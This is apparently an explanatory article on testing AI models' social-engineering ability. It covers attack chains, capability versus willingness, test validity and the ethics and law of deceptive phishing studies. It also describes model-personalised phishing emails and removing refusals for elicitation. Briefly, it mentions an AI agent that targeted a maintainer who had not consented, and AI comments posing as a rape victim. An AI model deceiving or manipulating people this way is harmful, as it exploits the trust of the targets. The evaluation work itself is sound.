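# Designing Safe and Valid Tests of AI Social Engineering

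## What a social-engineering test has to measure

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving or manipulating a person to obtain access, information or an action, such as entry to a building, a password or a bank transfer. One definition in the glossary entry *social engineering* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the deceiver as associating with the victim "to gain confidence and trust", which often takes more than one message. Much of this work consists of writing and conversation, which language models can do. AI developers and outside researchers have therefore begun to test how good models are at social engineering, partly because nobody can credibly claim that a model is safe because it lacks this ability unless someone has tested for it.

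In one example of an intrusion, a man calls a company's help desk, says he is an IT contractor locked out of his account, and asks for a password reset. The account belongs to a real contractor whom the caller is impersonating.

This is voice phishing, which is social engineering by phone or other voice call. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists it as a variant of spear phishing. The man's borrowed identity and his story about the lockout are a pretext. Pretexting means winning cooperation through an invented identity and story, usually over several exchanges. *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the example of posing as an IT support technician or an auditor. If the man had emailed the whole staff a link to a fake login page, that would have been phishing, which sends one deceptive message to many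 people. An email written for one help-desk worker, mentioning her manager's name and her current project, would have been spear phishing. The categories overlap. Phishing usually contains some pretext, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1566.004 Spearphishing Voice Mappings* notes, but a fake login page alone is hardly an invented scenario.

The example resembles real attacks. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory updated in July 2025, describes how a criminal group of that name telephones a company several times. In the early calls, the attackers learn how the help desk resets passwords and what details it asks for. In the last call, they persuade the help desk to reset an employee's password or to move the employee's second login factor to a device they control.

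### The con as a chain of steps

The caller first finds out who staffs the help desk, which contractors the company uses, and what a reset requires. Impersonation typically follows reconnaissance of this kind, according to MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026). The call then has to reach a worker, who has to stay on the line and engage. Over the following minutes, the caller earns some trust and makes the request. If the worker complies, the caller still has to log in before anyone notices and get past whatever else protects the account.

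The chance of a breach is then a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar reads "given":

P(breach) = P(reached) × P(reply | reached) × P(comply | reply) × P(usable access | comply)

With invented but not absurd numbers, the caller reaches the worker nine times in ten, she engages in 40% of those cases, a quarter of those conversations end in a reset, and half the resets give access he can use:

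0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

There are seven steps but only four factors. The probability of compliance covers both trust and the request. Research has no separate factor because poor research lowers the rate of reply or compliance later. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sometimes treats reconnaissance the same way, setting its success at 100% and accounting for its quality in the later steps.

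In this example, a test that observes only the conversation would yield 25%, more than five times the chance of a breach, and a test of whether people answer the phone would yield 90%. Both figures would be correct, but neither is the chance of a breach. Because that chance is a product of the separate rates, doubling either the reply rate or the compliance rate would double it to 9%.

Repetition matters at least as much. If fifty such calls were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90%. (They would not be quite independent, since a help desk that has caught one impostor is likely to be warier of the next.) Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) account for repetition in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They model a spear-phishing attack on a large company as a chain of conditional probabilities,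 preceded by the number of attackers and their attempts per year and followed by the money lost.

P(comply | reply) describes people who chose to engage with a stranger on the phone, and they are probably more trusting or less busy than the people who hung up. An experimenter who pays volunteers to talk measures compliance in a different population, so multiplying that compliance rate by a reply rate from another study gives a number with no clear meaning.

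The formula simplifies in other ways too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, whose attack models also assume that every step must succeed, point out that this logic treats each step as either a success or a failure, so it cannot represent partial success. It also poorly represents an attacker who repeats a step and finds it easier the second time, such as a caller who rings back knowing what the help desk asks for. Errors in the factors also compound. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker completes one kind of network intrusion. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gives 0.084, while evidence on the whole chain gives 0.60, and the paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. A chain is useful for seeing what a test leaves out, but calculating risk from it requires at least some evidence about the whole chain.

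### Capability, willingness and uplift

Now suppose a language model makes the call or tells the caller what to say. Capability is whether the model can obtain the reset when it performs at its best. Willingness, usually called propensity in the literature, is how readily the model does such a thing when asked. The word "willingness" doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a human attacker could do without it.

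A single score can blur capability and willingness, as Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) argue in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, a small pilot on political persuasion. Two models may both refuse a blatant request to manipulate people. If the evaluator scores refusal as low risk, both get the same good score, which doesn't show how either would respond to a subtler request that looks like ordinary advocacy. Tests of social engineering are especially prone to this problem because a request for a password reset, for example, is routine when the sender is genuine.

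A refusal is evidence about a model's willingness under one wording and one set of safeguards, not about its ability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues make this distinction in their attack model by splitting the relevant step into the probability that an attacker gets access to the model's capability and the probability of success given that access. Refusals are relevant to the first probability. Only the second applies to an attacker who defeats the safeguards, or who holds the model's weights and can retrain it. For the spear-phishing tests of Llama 3 in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's set of security tests, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used "helpful-only" versions of the models, without the usual safety training, so that the effect of that training would not be mistaken for a lack of skill.

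Even a cooperative model may show less than it can do. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, additional training or the removal of refusals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A poor score means little without that effort. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, regard evaluations as setting only a lower bound on what a model can do, even with elicitation.

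Measuring uplift requires a comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Its main measure is the ratio of assisted to unassisted human performance. If a novice caller succeeds in 1.5% of attempts alone and 4.5% with the model's help, the ratio is 3. For a practised con artist who succeeds in 4% alone and 4.5% with the same model, it is about 1.1. If the model also reaches 4.5% with no human involved, the novice adds nothing to its performance.

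The ratio can miss risks in social engineering. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where the unaided person could not do the task at all, as an alarm signal. That makes sense for building a weapon, but almost anyone can telephone a help desk and lie, so the ratio will rarely be infinite for social engineering. A model might also let one criminal make ten thousand calls without changing the success rate per call. Murray, Quarks and colleagues therefore distinguish between gains in the success of each attack, the number of attacks, and the ability to target larger and better-defended victims. A test that reports success per conversation covers only the first.

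### Valid measurements and fair comparisons

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology and suits abilities that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks the evidence for it into parts that are easy to apply to the help-desk call. One part is coverage, which is poor if a panel grades only the caller's opening lines for persuasiveness, because those lines are a small part of the con. Another is whether the score predicts an outside criterion, such as resets actually granted. The score should also correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones, because a "persuasion" score that only tracks fluent English measures language skill.

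Few AI tests of any kind have passed such checks, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). For social engineering, sometimes no suitable test exists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues wanted to link phishing risk to a benchmark but found none for social engineering that met their needs. They used benchmarks of hacking and software flaws instead, which they list as a limitation. This substitution assumes that skill at finding bugs goes along with skill at deceiving a help-desk worker, which may be true.

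Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in a test matches behaviour in ordinary life. The help-desk worker has other callers waiting, a manager who counts closed tickets, and no particular reason to expect fraud. A volunteer asked to imagine being her, or a language model instructed to play her part, is not in that situation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call manipulation a "dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it succeeds only if a person changes course. They argue that a benchmark of the model's text alone cannot establish this, and that the value of a test with simulated users depends on how closely the simulation matches human behaviour.

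Tests on real people require a different compromise, because an experimenter cannot ethically empty a volunteer's bank account. The test instead measures a proxy outcome, a harmless act that stands in for the harmful one, such as clicking a link or installing a benign app. But people may do the harmless act precisely because it is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking proxies against one another. Performance on a proxy should predict performance on similar tasks, explaining more than, for example, a quarter of the variation in data the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. That threshold is modest, and meeting it on safe tasks would not show that the proxy also predicts performance on the dangerous one.

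Whichever outcome a test measures, the raw rate means little alone. Some recipients will click on anything, and spam filters and the time of day also affect the rate. Sending a generic message to similar people at the same time provides a baseline. A novice's attempt shows what an unskilled attacker could manage without the model, and an expert's shows how much room the model has to improve. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with much of this design. It compared generic and tailored emails, with people and a model each writing both kinds.

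### Why people are harder to test than software

To test whether a model can break into a server, an evaluator can run the attack a hundred times and restore the machine after each attempt. The test has no human target who could become suspicious or be wronged.

A target's hesitation changes what the attacker tries next, so conversations take different paths and a fixed set of test questions cannot stand in for them. The attacker may also ask for information late in the conversation or not at all. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues simulate such exchanges between language models in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025). They argue that an attacker may spend a whole conversation building trust for a later attack, so their scale of success gives credit for trust gained as well as for information extracted. A test that counts only surrendered passwords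 would score that conversation as a failure.

People also learn from being tested. Once a worker knows about the trick, repeating the test on her no longer measures the same thing, and she will probably tell colleagues who have yet to take part. The only remedy is to recruit new participants, who differ from one another in temperament, training and mood. At a true success rate of 4.5%, two hundred calls produce about nine breaches, a result compatible with true rates from roughly 2% to 8%. A study of that size could easily miss a model that doubled the attacker's success. Each of the two hundred participants can also be harmed by embarrassment, trouble with an employer or the discovery that a friendly conversation was a deception.

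Researchers have settled on five broad designs, each of which gives up some part of the chain to make the rest observable.

| Design | Steps it observes | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails sent to staff or students | Contact and reply (usually a click), sometimes compliance; research too, if the model gathers the information | Recipients who did not expect a test, and their institution |
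| Informed participants and actors | Trust and the request, as judged or acted out; compliance as stated or performed | Participants, lightly, since they know it is a test |
| Live conversations with deceived volunteers | Reply, trust, request and compliance, usually with a proxy outcome | The volunteers |
| Language model as simulated victim | Trust, request and compliance, all in simulation | No participant; outsiders, if the attack material leaks |
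| Multi-step task with a scripted target | Research, contact, request and use of access; the script fixes compliance in advance | No participant; outsiders, if the model's actions escape the test environment |

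## Consent, deception and the law when people are the targets

A help-desk worker who knows that a researcher will call this week with a false story will suspect every caller, so the test will measure how she behaves when warned. If nobody warns her, the test can capture her ordinary behaviour, but she has not consented to it. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, describe ethics and accuracy in such tests as "two requirements of contradictory forces". They define an ethical experiment as one that exposes participants to no risk, and an accurate experiment as one whose success rate matches that of a real attack. A safeguard that makes the test feel less like an attack can therefore make the result less accurate.

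### The principles and the conditions for a waiver

Ethics boards in the United States usually reason from the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles for biomedical and behavioural research. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, mainly through informed consent. Beneficence means reducing harm and weighing what remains against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burden, so a researcher should not single out a company's cleaners for phishing just because they are the least likely to complain.

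The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted these principles to computing research and added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) explains that under this principle, researchers should check that a study is legal, be as open about it as they can, and take responsibility if something goes wrong. They should also protect people who are involved in the system under study but are not participants, such as a colleague whose name appears on a fake email.

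The Common Rule is the US regulation for federally supported research on human subjects. It allows an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB), to waive or alter informed consent under certain conditions. A company that tests its own model with its own money generally falls outside the rule, though it can follow the conditions voluntarily.

One condition is that the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life. Phishing researchers usually argue that people receive real phishing emails all the time, so a harmless imitation adds little risk. This argument is persuasive for a fake parcel notice. It is less persuasive when the target's own university or employer is behind the deception, since most people don't expect either to trick them, and it fails when a caller invents a medical emergency in the family.

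The researcher must also show that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* asks investigators for enough information to establish that they cannot answer the question any other way. For a phishing test, the researcher must show that a warning would ruin the measurement, which researchers tend to assert without evidence. Similarly, the researcher may use identifiable data only if the study would be impracticable without it. The person analysing the clicks rarely needs the recipients' names, even though somebody needs their addresses to send the emails.

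The waiver also must not harm people's rights or welfare (University of Arizona, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, 2024). In a phishing test, a click should not affect anyone's job or grades, and nobody should store the passwords people enter. Under William & Mary's guidance, researchers should also check whether the deception raises the risk beyond what participants would have accepted had they known everything. Researchers should debrief participants "whenever appropriate", which leaves much to their judgment, and phishing researchers have disagreed about how to apply it.

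### How much people know beforehand

With full consent, participants know that they will see phishing messages or talk to someone who may deceive them. The study needs no waiver of consent, but its results reflect how people behave when they are on their guard.

Researchers can instead recruit people with an incomplete description of the study. Rahman and Wali (2022), in *Users Really Do Respond To Smishing*, did this to study phishing by text message. They advertised a behavioural study of how well text messages convey information, obtained consent and phone numbers, and did not mention that the texts would be fraudulent. Their IRB approved the plan. They sent each person at most two messages, debriefed those who responded, and obtained a letter from the university's IT department promising to reassure anyone who called in alarm. The first round of messages reached 260 people, of whom 44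 (17%) responded. The share who were fooled was probably lower, because the researchers counted any response as a possible success and half of all text replies were the word "STOP".

These volunteers had chosen to be in a study, though not to be deceived. In a stronger form of authorised deception, participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them. The Common Rule favours this approach by exempting some brief, harmless behavioural experiments that involve deception only if participants have accepted the deception beforehand. The weakness is that people who have just given a researcher their phone number may be more suspicious of strange texts than other people, or more willing to answer them.

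Many companies use general notice, telling staff that simulated phishing happens but not when. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company that gave such notice. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Nobody told the employees about the study, and they gave no informed consent and received no debriefing. Those who fell for an email learned that it had been a test only if they were in the half assigned to see a training page afterwards.

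The company's head of information security approved the study. The researchers did not apply to their university's ethics board, because its guidelines did not require approval for analysing anonymised data. This was within the rules, but that reason fits the analysis better than it fits the study's design. On the researchers' advice, the company had divided its staff at random into twelve groups with different warnings, training and feedback.

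In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), the same research group studied 4,554 employees who each received three simulated emails over six weeks. The employees again had only general notice, but this time an IRB approved the study and waived consent, and the company sent a debriefing email at the end. Participants had 60 days to opt out, and 14 did.

These studies also help show whether warning people is practicable. In the 2021 study, 32% of employees clicked at least once even though they knew that their employer ran phishing exercises. More might have clicked without that knowledge, and the study had no comparison group to test this. But people still fall for phishing emails after a general notice, so a researcher who wants to give no notice should have to explain why the study needs the extra realism.

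### Staff as subjects

Employees can't easily refuse an exercise that their employer runs, and a consent form may not help much. European data-protection regulators have long doubted that employees' consent to an employer is freely given. The small number of opt-outs in 2024 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Almost nobody may have minded, or few people may have read the email or wanted to object to their company's security department.

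A failed test also creates a record of an employee's mistake, and Lain and colleagues note that in some companies employees who fail repeatedly can lose their internet access or even put their jobs at risk. For the 2021 study, the company kept individual results within a small security team and assured the researchers that it would not use them to assess performance. The researchers received only anonymised data, which included attributes such as age, gender and level of computer use.

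To find out whether mild consequences make people more careful, the company in the 2024 study emailed employees in the "deterrent" groups after they failed a test and copied in their managers. By the paper's counts, 414 people in those groups failed at least once. Supervisors also enforced the training for employees who received it a day late. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that failing could cause discomfort and embarrassment, but they argue that the waiver did not harm participants' welfare because the only consequence of failing was mandatory training after a second failure. An employee whose manager learns that she typed her password into a fake website might reasonably count that as a consequence too. A board could have asked for an outside training provider to do the checking instead.

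The evidence is mixed on whether people learn from simulations, although employers and researchers often use this to justify them. In the 2021 study, 801 employees in the group with the training page clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it, so the training seems to have made people slightly worse at avoiding phishing. The 2024 study found some benefit, which it attributed to the reminder rather than the content of the training. Some of the 25 employees interviewed had mistaken the tests for real attacks, and the training page for a sign that the company had blocked one. The promise of learning is therefore a weak reason to waive consent unless the researchers can show that people learn what the training is meant to teach.

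### The Indiana experiment and its bystanders

In April 2005, students at Indiana University received an email that appeared to come from a friend. It contained a short greeting and a link to a website outside the university that asked for their university username and password. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Social Phishing* (2007), had identified the friendships from public social-network pages. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The site checked each password against the university's login system without storing it. Valid credentials were entered by 72% of the students who received the "friend" email and 16% of the control group.

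Nobody told the students about the study beforehand. According to the Indiana Daily Student's *'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005), Peter Finn, chair of the university's Human Subjects Committee, said that in approving the study, the committee considered whether the risk exceeded that of daily life, whether surprise was necessary, how the lack of consent would affect the students, and whether the researchers would debrief them properly. These considerations are close to the Common Rule's conditions. The committee also hoped the students would learn something.

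The debriefing email invited everyone to comment on a blog, and many responded angrily. Some called the study illegal or demanded that the university expel the researchers. The 1,731 people in the study made 30 complaints to the campus support centre and seven requests to be excluded. Jagatic and colleagues report that most of the 440 blog posts supported the experiment, but this is poor evidence of what the students thought, because anyone could post and a popular technology site had linked to the blog. Some outsiders insulted the students who had complained, and the researchers closed the blog after three days.

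Of those 1,731 people, 810 had received no test email but were the "friends" whose names and addresses the researchers had borrowed. One of them, Rebecca Shakespeare, found out when a friend asked why she was sending strange messages. She told the Indiana Daily Student, in *Students go 'phishing' for user info* (2005), that she had worried about her computer and felt used. When she called the university's IT support service, it suggested that her computer might have a virus. Jagatic and colleagues concede that some of these people may have changed passwords or installed antivirus software for no reason, near the end of the semester.

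The support staff could not help her because they did not know either. The paper describes considerable coordination with the university's IT policy and security offices, which is compatible with the newspaper's report that the researchers had not informed the support service. The university's IT security officer guessed that the researchers wanted support staff to react as they would to a real attack. If so, the staff were also unwitting subjects, though nobody counted them as such. Companies have the same problem with impersonation. In the 2021 study by Lain and colleagues, the company cancelled a simulated fraud email in the name of a chief executive because it caused confusion in the workplace.

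After the experiment, Indiana's IT offices began a campus-wide campaign warning that phishing can appear to come from friends. Finn and Markus Jakobsson, the study's faculty adviser, later questioned whether debriefing is appropriate in naturalistic phishing studies. CAIDA, an internet research centre, called that position questionable on its blog. There is a case for their doubt, because someone who ignored the email, or never learned that it was a test, may feel no distress until a researcher explains it. But if researchers avoid this distress by not telling people about the test, nobody can complain or withdraw, so a low number of complaints means very little.

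### The Zurich comments on Reddit

Twenty years later, a team from the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025. The team posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments, and its users did not know they were talking to an AI or taking part in a study. The identities the accounts claimed included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

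The study tried to change opinions rather than obtain access or information, so it was not strictly a test of social engineering. But it involved the same deception as such tests, and the researchers' main justification was also the same. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they wrote that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

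An ethics committee reviewed the project and, as Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post*, advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Calling the project "approved" would leave out this advice. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A researcher could therefore ignore the committee's main advice and still say that the study had gone through ethics review.

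The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the university had rejected their request to block publication. The university had formally warned the principal investigator but maintained that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Within days Reddit announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee announced a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

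That last change might have prevented the dispute. An interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compares moderators to a school's administration, whose permission a researcher would seek before experimenting on pupils. The interviewee also thought that the trauma-therapist persona alone would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. The Zurich team could have tried a test like this first, although it cannot show whether real users change their minds.

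Even a downloaded copy contains the words of people who never agreed to be in a study. The Indiana team built its attack from pages that students had published themselves, yet some of those students assumed the researchers had broken into their address books. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Consent matters even more in a spear phishing test, because the model gathers scattered public facts about a person to deceive that person or a colleague.

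### Legal exposure

Ethics approval does not make a study legal. Xiao and colleagues observe that many academics either never consider the legal risk or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it. When they were planning to test online age checks with disguises and identity cards, they prepared for hacking law but found that fraud law was the obstacle.

To prove wire fraud in the US, a prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded. A phishing test plainly involves deception and the internet. The researcher can argue that she meant to take nothing, but this defence is weakened by the US Supreme Court's holding that confidential business information can be property. A test caller who persuades a help-desk worker to read out internal procedures may therefore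 have obtained property. Prosecutors have already brought a wire fraud charge over something close to research, accusing Aaron Swartz because he had disguised his identity while downloading academic articles in bulk.

Separate statutes cover identity fraud and the misuse of credentials. Logging in with a password obtained by trickery can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under it. Xiao and colleagues find no equally settled protection for such research under fraud law. Wiretap law, which they mention only in passing, matters for voice phishing. US federal law generally allows one party to a call to record it, but California and several other states require everyone's consent, which a person who does not know about the test cannot give.

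In Europe, processing personal data without consent can be lawful. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the EU's data-protection regulation, research can rest on a public-interest basis instead, with an exemption for some sensitive data. Researchers still need to establish which basis applies before they start. In the Zurich case, the canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about possible violations, particularly the apparent profiling of some Reddit users.

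Consent from the target organisation is the best protection. Xiao and colleagues say it removes most of the fraud risk, and they also advise researchers to deceive no more than the study needs and to avoid obtaining anything of value. The company in the Lain studies met the last condition by recording that someone had submitted a password without recording the password itself. But an employer's permission does not cover a bank whose name appears in the email, or a friend whose address the researcher borrows. Members of the same research team also face different risks, since a foreign graduate student convicted of fraud could lose her visa.

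Xiao and colleagues argue that the law should be more permissive towards this kind of work, because uncertainty deters universities and funders, and officials who dislike a line of research could use fraud law to threaten it. As a model, they cite cases about undercover journalists, including one in which a federal appeals court held that a scheme to expose bad practices was not fraudulent. Another court recognised a free-speech interest in harmlessly misrepresenting one's identity to a website. Both precedents fit a researcher who investigates a company better than one who deceives an ordinary employee who has done nothing wrong. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the Zurich experiment unethical without qualification, and argued that the public needs ethical and transparent experiments on technology.

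### Whether harmless deception is still wrong

Some critics, among them the psychologist Diana Baumrind and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, have opposed all deception in research. One version of this view holds that deception is wrong because it takes a decision away from someone, whether or not harm follows. The researcher uses the help-desk worker for a purpose she does not know about and gives her no chance to refuse. On this view, the deception is wrong even if the call did her no harm or most of her colleagues would have agreed to it. Counts of complaints and opt-outs don't justify it either, because they show only who objected afterwards. Critics also worry that routine deception gives people less reason to believe researchers, and gives members of a forum like r/changemyview less reason to believe each other.

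Researchers who deceive people without their consent usually argue that real criminals will deceive the same people with worse results, and that defending against these attacks requires knowing how they work. Filippo Menczer, who taught the course behind the Indiana study, compared it to testing whether passers-by will help someone who collapses in the street, which would not work if they knew about the test beforehand. Xiao and colleagues accept deception in security research if no less deceptive method would work, the value of the study warrants it, and bystanders face minimal harm or none. These limits are sensible, but they don't answer someone who thinks that a good result cannot make up for denying people the choice to take part.

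A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested a reply that comes closer, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok. People can agree to a kind of secret without knowing its details, as citizens may accept that war plans stay secret. A forum's members or a company's staff could decide in advance whether to allow a certain type of deceptive test, which would give them back part of the decision. Bok's argument favours authorised deception, and general notice with a real way to opt out, over no notice. It requires more than telling staff about simulations they cannot decline.

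### When the deceiver is an adaptive AI

The Indiana committee could read the entire deception before approving it, since it consisted of a few words and a link. A board cannot do this when a model writes each message in response to the target's last reply, so it has to approve specific limits instead. In the Zurich study, people checked every comment for harm and still let through a comment in which the model posed as a rape victim. A board should therefore ask which identities, emotional appeals and requests the model may never use, and who decided on that list. It should also ask whether the model needs to pose as a human, or as a particular real person.

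A study plan should state who can stop the conversation and how quickly. A reviewer can hold an email for an hour before it goes out. A telephone call leaves no time to review each sentence, so either a person must listen and be able to cut in, or an automatic filter must do it. The board should see how often that filter fails. People who do not know they are in a study cannot decide to leave it, and this matters more the longer the contact lasts. For that reason, the seven-day trust study, one of the live-conversation experiments, needed its own safeguards.

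The board should ask how many trials the researchers ran with simulated victims or informed volunteers, and should ask to see transcripts, including the worst ones. If one conversation in 500 goes badly wrong, a pilot of 50 conversations will miss the problem about nine times in ten, while a study of 1,000 people has an 86% chance of including at least one such conversation. Average distress in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence of whether the study poses minimal risk. If the researchers change the model or its instructions partway through, the earlier trials no longer show what participants will experience, and the study should go back to the board.

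A target may also tell the model things that a fixed email would not have drawn out, such as an illness or a colleague's secret. This raises the questions of who will read the conversation, whether the company that runs the model receives a copy, and whether the participant can have it deleted. Unless something prevents it, the model may also name or contact people outside the study, and an AI agent has already targeted an open-source maintainer who had not consented to any test. Debriefing is harder too, because a thousand people who received the same email need only one explanation, but a model may have told each of them a different lie, and each needs to know which parts of the conversation were false.

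## Field experiments with phishing emails sent to staff and students

The largest experiments on AI and social engineering have used email, partly because it is easier to supervise than a live conversation. A model writes phishing messages, and a university or company sends them to people going about their day. The researchers usually report a click rate, which is the share of recipients who follow the link.

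Click rates for AI-written emails range from under 4% to more than 50%, and the results conflict on whether models write better phishing emails than people do. Differences in experimental design explain much of the variation.

### How the experiment works

Researchers first need an institution that will let them deceive its members. Czybik and colleagues worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, whose security office already sent staff simulated phishing emails as training. As is common in Europe, neither the university nor the researchers' own institute has an ethics board like an American IRB. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the experiment instead, and the university's elected staff council approved the training, including a rule that nobody could opt out. Nobody asked the recipients for consent. The council also required anonymity so that managers could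 not punish anyone for clicking. Because the data was anonymous, people could not withdraw theirs afterwards.

The researchers then assign recipients at random to the kinds of email they want to compare, because some people click much more readily than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not, and stable differences between people explained most of that gap. If one group contained more habitual clickers, its email would look more persuasive than it was. Colleagues may also warn each other. As a precaution, the study in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) spread participants at random over 30 groups so that people in the same department were less likely to discuss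 the emails.

The next step is to write the messages. A generic email uses the same text for every recipient. For personalised emails, Czybik and colleagues built an automated process that searched the web for each person's address, summarised the results in a short profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented senders, and wrote an email to match. People read all the emails before sending and removed four with inappropriate content.

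Researchers have to decide whether their test emails should bypass the spam filter. Czybik and colleagues put their server on the university's list of trusted senders, so the filter could not block their emails. This suits a study of how people react to an email, but it leaves out an obstacle that a real attacker faces. Keeping the filter active tests more of the attack, but a low click rate could then mean either that people were careful or that the emails never arrived.

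Each email contains a unique link, and a server records when someone opens that link. Some security software opens links automatically to scan them, so researchers need a way to exclude those clicks. The link leads to a harmless page, which usually explains that the email was a test and gives advice on spotting phishing emails. If the page imitates a login form, the software can record that someone submitted it and discard whatever they typed. At Braunschweig, everyone received a debriefing message a week after the last test email.

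### Personalised emails at a German university

Czybik and colleagues targeted 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. They picked 100 of these employees at random to receive emails personalised by a human. Of the others, 3,310 received emails personalised by a model, and 600 received a generic email for comparison. The remaining 3,731 employees had no public profile and could receive only generic emails.

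| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%. The 10.0% rate is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%.

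The paper also reports that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. This figure compares all personalised emails, whether written by AI or a person (354 clicks from 3,276 emails), with all generic ones (144 clicks from 3,653). *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives a factor of 2.4 for AI-personalised emails. That matches the ratio of their 10.0% click rate to the 4.1% rate for the human-written generic email alone.

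Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation. Most people who received a generic email had no public profile, and only 3.6% of them clicked, compared with 5.9% of people with a profile who received the same emails. A fairer comparison uses only people with profiles, because the researchers assigned them to generic or personalised emails at random. Among them, 330 of 3,177 clicked on an email personalised by a model and 32 of 547 clicked on a generic one, a ratio of click rates of about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5).

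Even in this comparison, the emails differed in more than their personal details. The generic emails were about a password reset and a staff survey, while the model's emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and other academic business. Some people may have clicked because they preferred the topic.

More information about a person did not make the model's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group, and 6.3% for those with the longest, barely above the 5.5% rate for generic emails in that last group. Czybik and colleagues found that with long profiles, the model's emails strayed from the facts about the person and became vaguer. Another possible reason is that people with a large public presence receive many unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

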